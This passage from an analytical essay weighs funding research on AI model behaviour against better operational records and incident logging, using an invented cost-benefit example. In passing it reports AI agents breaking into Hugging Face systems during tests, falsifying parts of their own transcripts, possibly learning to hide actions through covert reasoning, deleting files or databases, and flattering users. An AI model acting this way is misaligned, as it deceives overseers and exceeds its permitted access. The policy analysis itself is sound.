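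Kapoor and Narayanan write that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, which weakens the case for relying on known fixes. The Institute for Security and Technology's *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* describes exercises in 2025 that simulated a loss of control at a leading AI company, and found that monitoring and response lagged well behind what models could do. So knowing the fix is not enough to justify the 10% reduction in the invented example. The funder would also need a way to get companies to apply it, such as free tools that include it by default, insurance conditions, or regulation.

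### The case for studying model behaviour

The strongest argument for research on models is that past incidents are a poor guide to future harm. Much of the data in the previous sections comes from face recognition, early self-driving cars and chatbots. More capable agents will have more access and take on longer tasks, so a bad choice could do far more damage.

In the invented example, harm from model behaviour would have to triple, from 40 units to 120, before research on models prevented as much harm as adoption. This assumes that harm from record failures stays at 60, but it may well grow too, because a company with a thousand agents has many more prompts and permissions to keep track of. If it does, model behaviour would still have to cause twice as much harm as record failures, instead of two-thirds as much, for research to match adoption.

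A single rare disaster could change that ratio with no sign of it in the data beforehand. If there is a 1% chance each year that a model causes a disaster of 10,000 units, this adds 100 units to the expected annual harm, as much as everything else in the example combined. Yet there is a 95% chance that five years of incident reports would contain no such disaster.

If research on models reduced this risk by the same 5%, it would now address 140 units and save 7, which is more than the 6 from adoption. If the chance of disaster were 0.1% a year, it would address 50 units and save only 2.5. The break-even point is 0.8% a year. Much of the disagreement about priorities is over whether the chance of disaster is above or below a threshold like this, which people can't determine from incident data.

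Narayanan and Kapoor object to using such numbers at all. In the Knight First Amendment Institute essay, they point out that insurers can estimate the risk of a car crash from past crashes, but AI catastrophe has no similar set of past events, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude. They call catastrophic misalignment a speculative risk, meaning that the true risk might be zero and that further research could help settle whether it is.

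This uncertainty is a good reason to distrust any precise figure, including those in the example. But a funder who refuses to estimate the risk still has to decide how much to spend on it. Spending nothing makes sense only if the risk is very small or no research would reduce it. The uncertainty also strengthens the case for some model research, since studying how models behave is one way to find out whether the risk is real.

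The same essay gives a reason to expect that dangerous models would be detected early. Before a company trusts a system with important decisions, the system has to work reliably on less important ones. A company would soon stop using a robot that stole paperclips because someone had asked for them quickly. The Hugging Face break-in is a problem for this argument because it happened during tests, before anyone had decided to trust the main model with customers. Kapoor and Narayanan now accept that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation.

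They still think the incident supports the view that the danger will grow gradually, because the agents attracted attention while they were far from causing serious harm and were bad at hiding what they had done. Many people in AI safety expect agents to get better at hiding their actions as they learn to reason covertly. Current evidence fits both views, since agents have falsified parts of their own transcripts, but clumsily enough for investigators to notice. Research on models is more urgent if that clumsiness is temporary.

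Still, model research should get credit for preventing only part of the expected harm from a disaster. OpenAI's remedies after the break-in covered both training and operations, and a future disaster might also require both a model willing to do harm and an operator who gave it the opportunity. A wrong record could even cause one by leading someone to run a test version without safeguards. The argument from severity therefore raises the value of secure operations too. It favours model research specifically only if barriers become less effective as models improve.

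### What companies would do anyway

Supporters of model research can also point out that outages drive away customers, so companies have a reason to fix them without a grant. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay gives self-driving cars as an example of safety being good for business. Waymo, reportedly the most cautious of the four companies the essay compares, did well, while Cruise and Uber's self-driving unit did not.

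A grant should get credit only for changes that would not have happened without it. If companies would soon have adopted three-quarters of the record-keeping practices anyway, the saving credited to the grant in the example falls from 6 units to 1.5, and research on models becomes the better choice.

However, the commercial argument is strong only when the company bears the loss and can see its cause. Even with an enormous financial reason to check which code was on its servers, Knight Capital failed to do so. The incentive is weaker when someone else suffers, as with the shoppers whom Rite Aid's system falsely identified. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media as a case where market pressure was probably too weak, partly because it is hard to prove that a recommendation algorithm caused a particular harm.

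Companies also have commercial reasons to improve their models. Customers don't want an agent that deletes their files or a chatbot that abuses them, and alignment training helped make language models good enough to sell. So a funder should discount ordinary work on obedience for the same reason as ordinary work on outages. The discount should be smaller for behaviour that customers like or don't notice, such as mild flattery, and for behaviour that might appear only in much more capable systems.

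Strauss and colleagues also point out that companies have the best data on how deployed AI causes harm, but publishing their findings could expose them to lawsuits. A company might quietly fix a problem and leave other companies to discover it themselves. This favours public funding for research on deployed systems, even where companies have good reasons to make the repairs themselves.

### How incident records would help model research

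Research on models competes with research on operations for money, but often depends on it for data, such as the exact context and model version behind a failure. Ezell and colleagues say that scientific understanding of how training causes bad behaviour is preliminary, and suggest using incidents such as GPT-4o's flattery to test explanations. Without records from real use, researchers have to rely on behaviour they provoke in a laboratory, which may have different causes.

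Strauss and colleagues propose giving outsiders regular access to three kinds of data about high-risk systems:

- logs of events, altered to protect users' privacy
- traces of how the system handled each request
- a description of each model, with its version number, training methods and known limitations

Approved academics would see limited samples, auditors would see more under confidentiality agreements, and regulators could demand the rest. Companies that took part would get some legal protection. The third item would make the logs useful for research on models, because researchers could then check whether a failure appears in one version and not in the next.

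Sharing operational records raises objections about privacy and cost. Removing personal details to protect privacy can also remove whatever triggered the failure, particularly when the trigger was something unusual in a user's documents. Researchers would still need access to the model, but shared records would help them choose what to examine, so studying the records and the model together would probably be more useful than studying them separately.

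Such joint work may be rare. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) analysed 6,442 papers and found that over 80% of collaborations stayed within either safety or ethics. Much of the research on audits and documentation belongs to ethics, so this finding gives some reason to think that people who study records seldom work with people who study models. However, the divide between safety and ethics is not the same as the one between models and operations, and people in any specialism tend to work with one another.

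A small joint study could also improve later funding decisions. Suppose the funder in the invented example thinks adoption is equally likely to cut harm from record failures by 10% or by 1%. Adoption would then save either 6 units or 0.6, an average of 3.3, so the funder would choose it over model research, which saves 2. If the study first showed which figure was right, the funder could choose adoption in the 10% case and model research in the 1% case, saving an average of 4 units. If savings are proportional to spending, the study would be worth funding as long as it used less than about 17% of the budget.

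### Record-keeping problems that still need research

It would be wasteful to pay researchers to rediscover version control. But not every problem on the records side has a known solution, and this table separates the two:

| Task | What operators can adopt now | What remains unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Identify the system in use | Log the model's identifier, prompt and settings, and compare them with the approved ones | Version numbers that indicate how much behaviour has changed |
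| Track data | Log which data went into which training run | Tracing a behaviour back to the data that produced it |
| Notice bad answers | Run fixed test questions before each release | Measuring quality on new questions during use |
| Undo a bad change | Keep the previous version and practise restoring it | Working out whether to change the model, the data or the software |
| Explain a failure | Log the inputs and outputs of each component | Connecting activity inside the model with logs of the system around it |

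Version numbering is harder for AI than for ordinary software. Software developers can use a convention in which going from 1.5 to 2.0 signals a larger change than going from 1.5 to 1.6. Murphy and Underwood say that AI is a long way from having an equivalent. A provider might retrain a model with little effect on a customer's work, then disrupt that work by changing one sentence of the system prompt. A useful version number would have to reflect the model's behaviour, and so far nobody can summarise that behaviour in a number that suits every customer.

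Measuring quality is at least as difficult. Murphy and Underwood give the example of a test question about how many legs humans have, for which the expected answer is "two". A more careful model might add that some people have one leg or none, and the test would count this as a decline in quality. Engineers can instead give a new model a small share of real requests and monitor the results. But users' behaviour changes over time, and several models may be running at once and influencing one another, so the engineers may have no stable baseline.

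Poor measurement also makes monitoring harder. An engineer can easily set an alarm for a server that stops responding, but an alarm for bad answers needs a measure of quality that stays stable from week to week. When an alarm goes off, engineers may not know what to restore. Training a new model can cost millions of dollars and take months, and even a change to the prompt can take days or weeks to test.

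Better data tracking would help both sides of the debate. Murphy and Underwood say that removing confidential material from the training data is the only technique they know to work for stopping a language model from leaking it when nobody is attacking the model. A developer can do that only with a good record of what the data contain. Tools for recording the history of data already exist, but establishing which part of a huge dataset caused a particular model behaviour is much harder, and is a research problem about models as much as about records.

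Logs from different parts of a system are also hard to combine. *AI Observability for Large Language Model Systems* (2026) reviews methods for monitoring a model's internal activity, its confidence, its reasoning and the computers it runs on. Researchers have made progress on each separately but have not explored several of the connections between them. If an agent deletes a database, an investigator might have a full trace of the commands and some evidence of what the model internally represented, but no reliable way to match the two.

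A newer problem with AI agents is how to write a record that an agent will act on. In the reconstructed incidents discussed earlier, giving agents only the relevant fact prevented less harm than also telling them what would happen if they went ahead. A list of settings that is clear enough for an engineer may therefore not be enough for an agent. Researchers could test different formats with little effort by using incidents that others have already reconstructed.

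The largest gap in the research is the lack of evidence that better records reduce harm at all. *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance* notes a lack of quantitative evidence even on whether companies that monitor their systems comply better with the rules. Sidhu and colleagues found no robust procedures for monitoring incidents or robust templates for reporting them, and proposed their own. Researchers could now compare these proposals with existing practice.

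A direct trial of better records would be hard to run because harmful incidents are fairly rare. Suppose that 5% of teams using AI have a harmful incident each year, and that better records would reduce this to 4.5%. Researchers would need roughly 28,000 teams in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. A more practical trial would measure something common, such as how often live settings differ from approved ones, or how long a team takes to notice a mismatch. Researchers would have to show separately that fewer mismatches lead to less harm.
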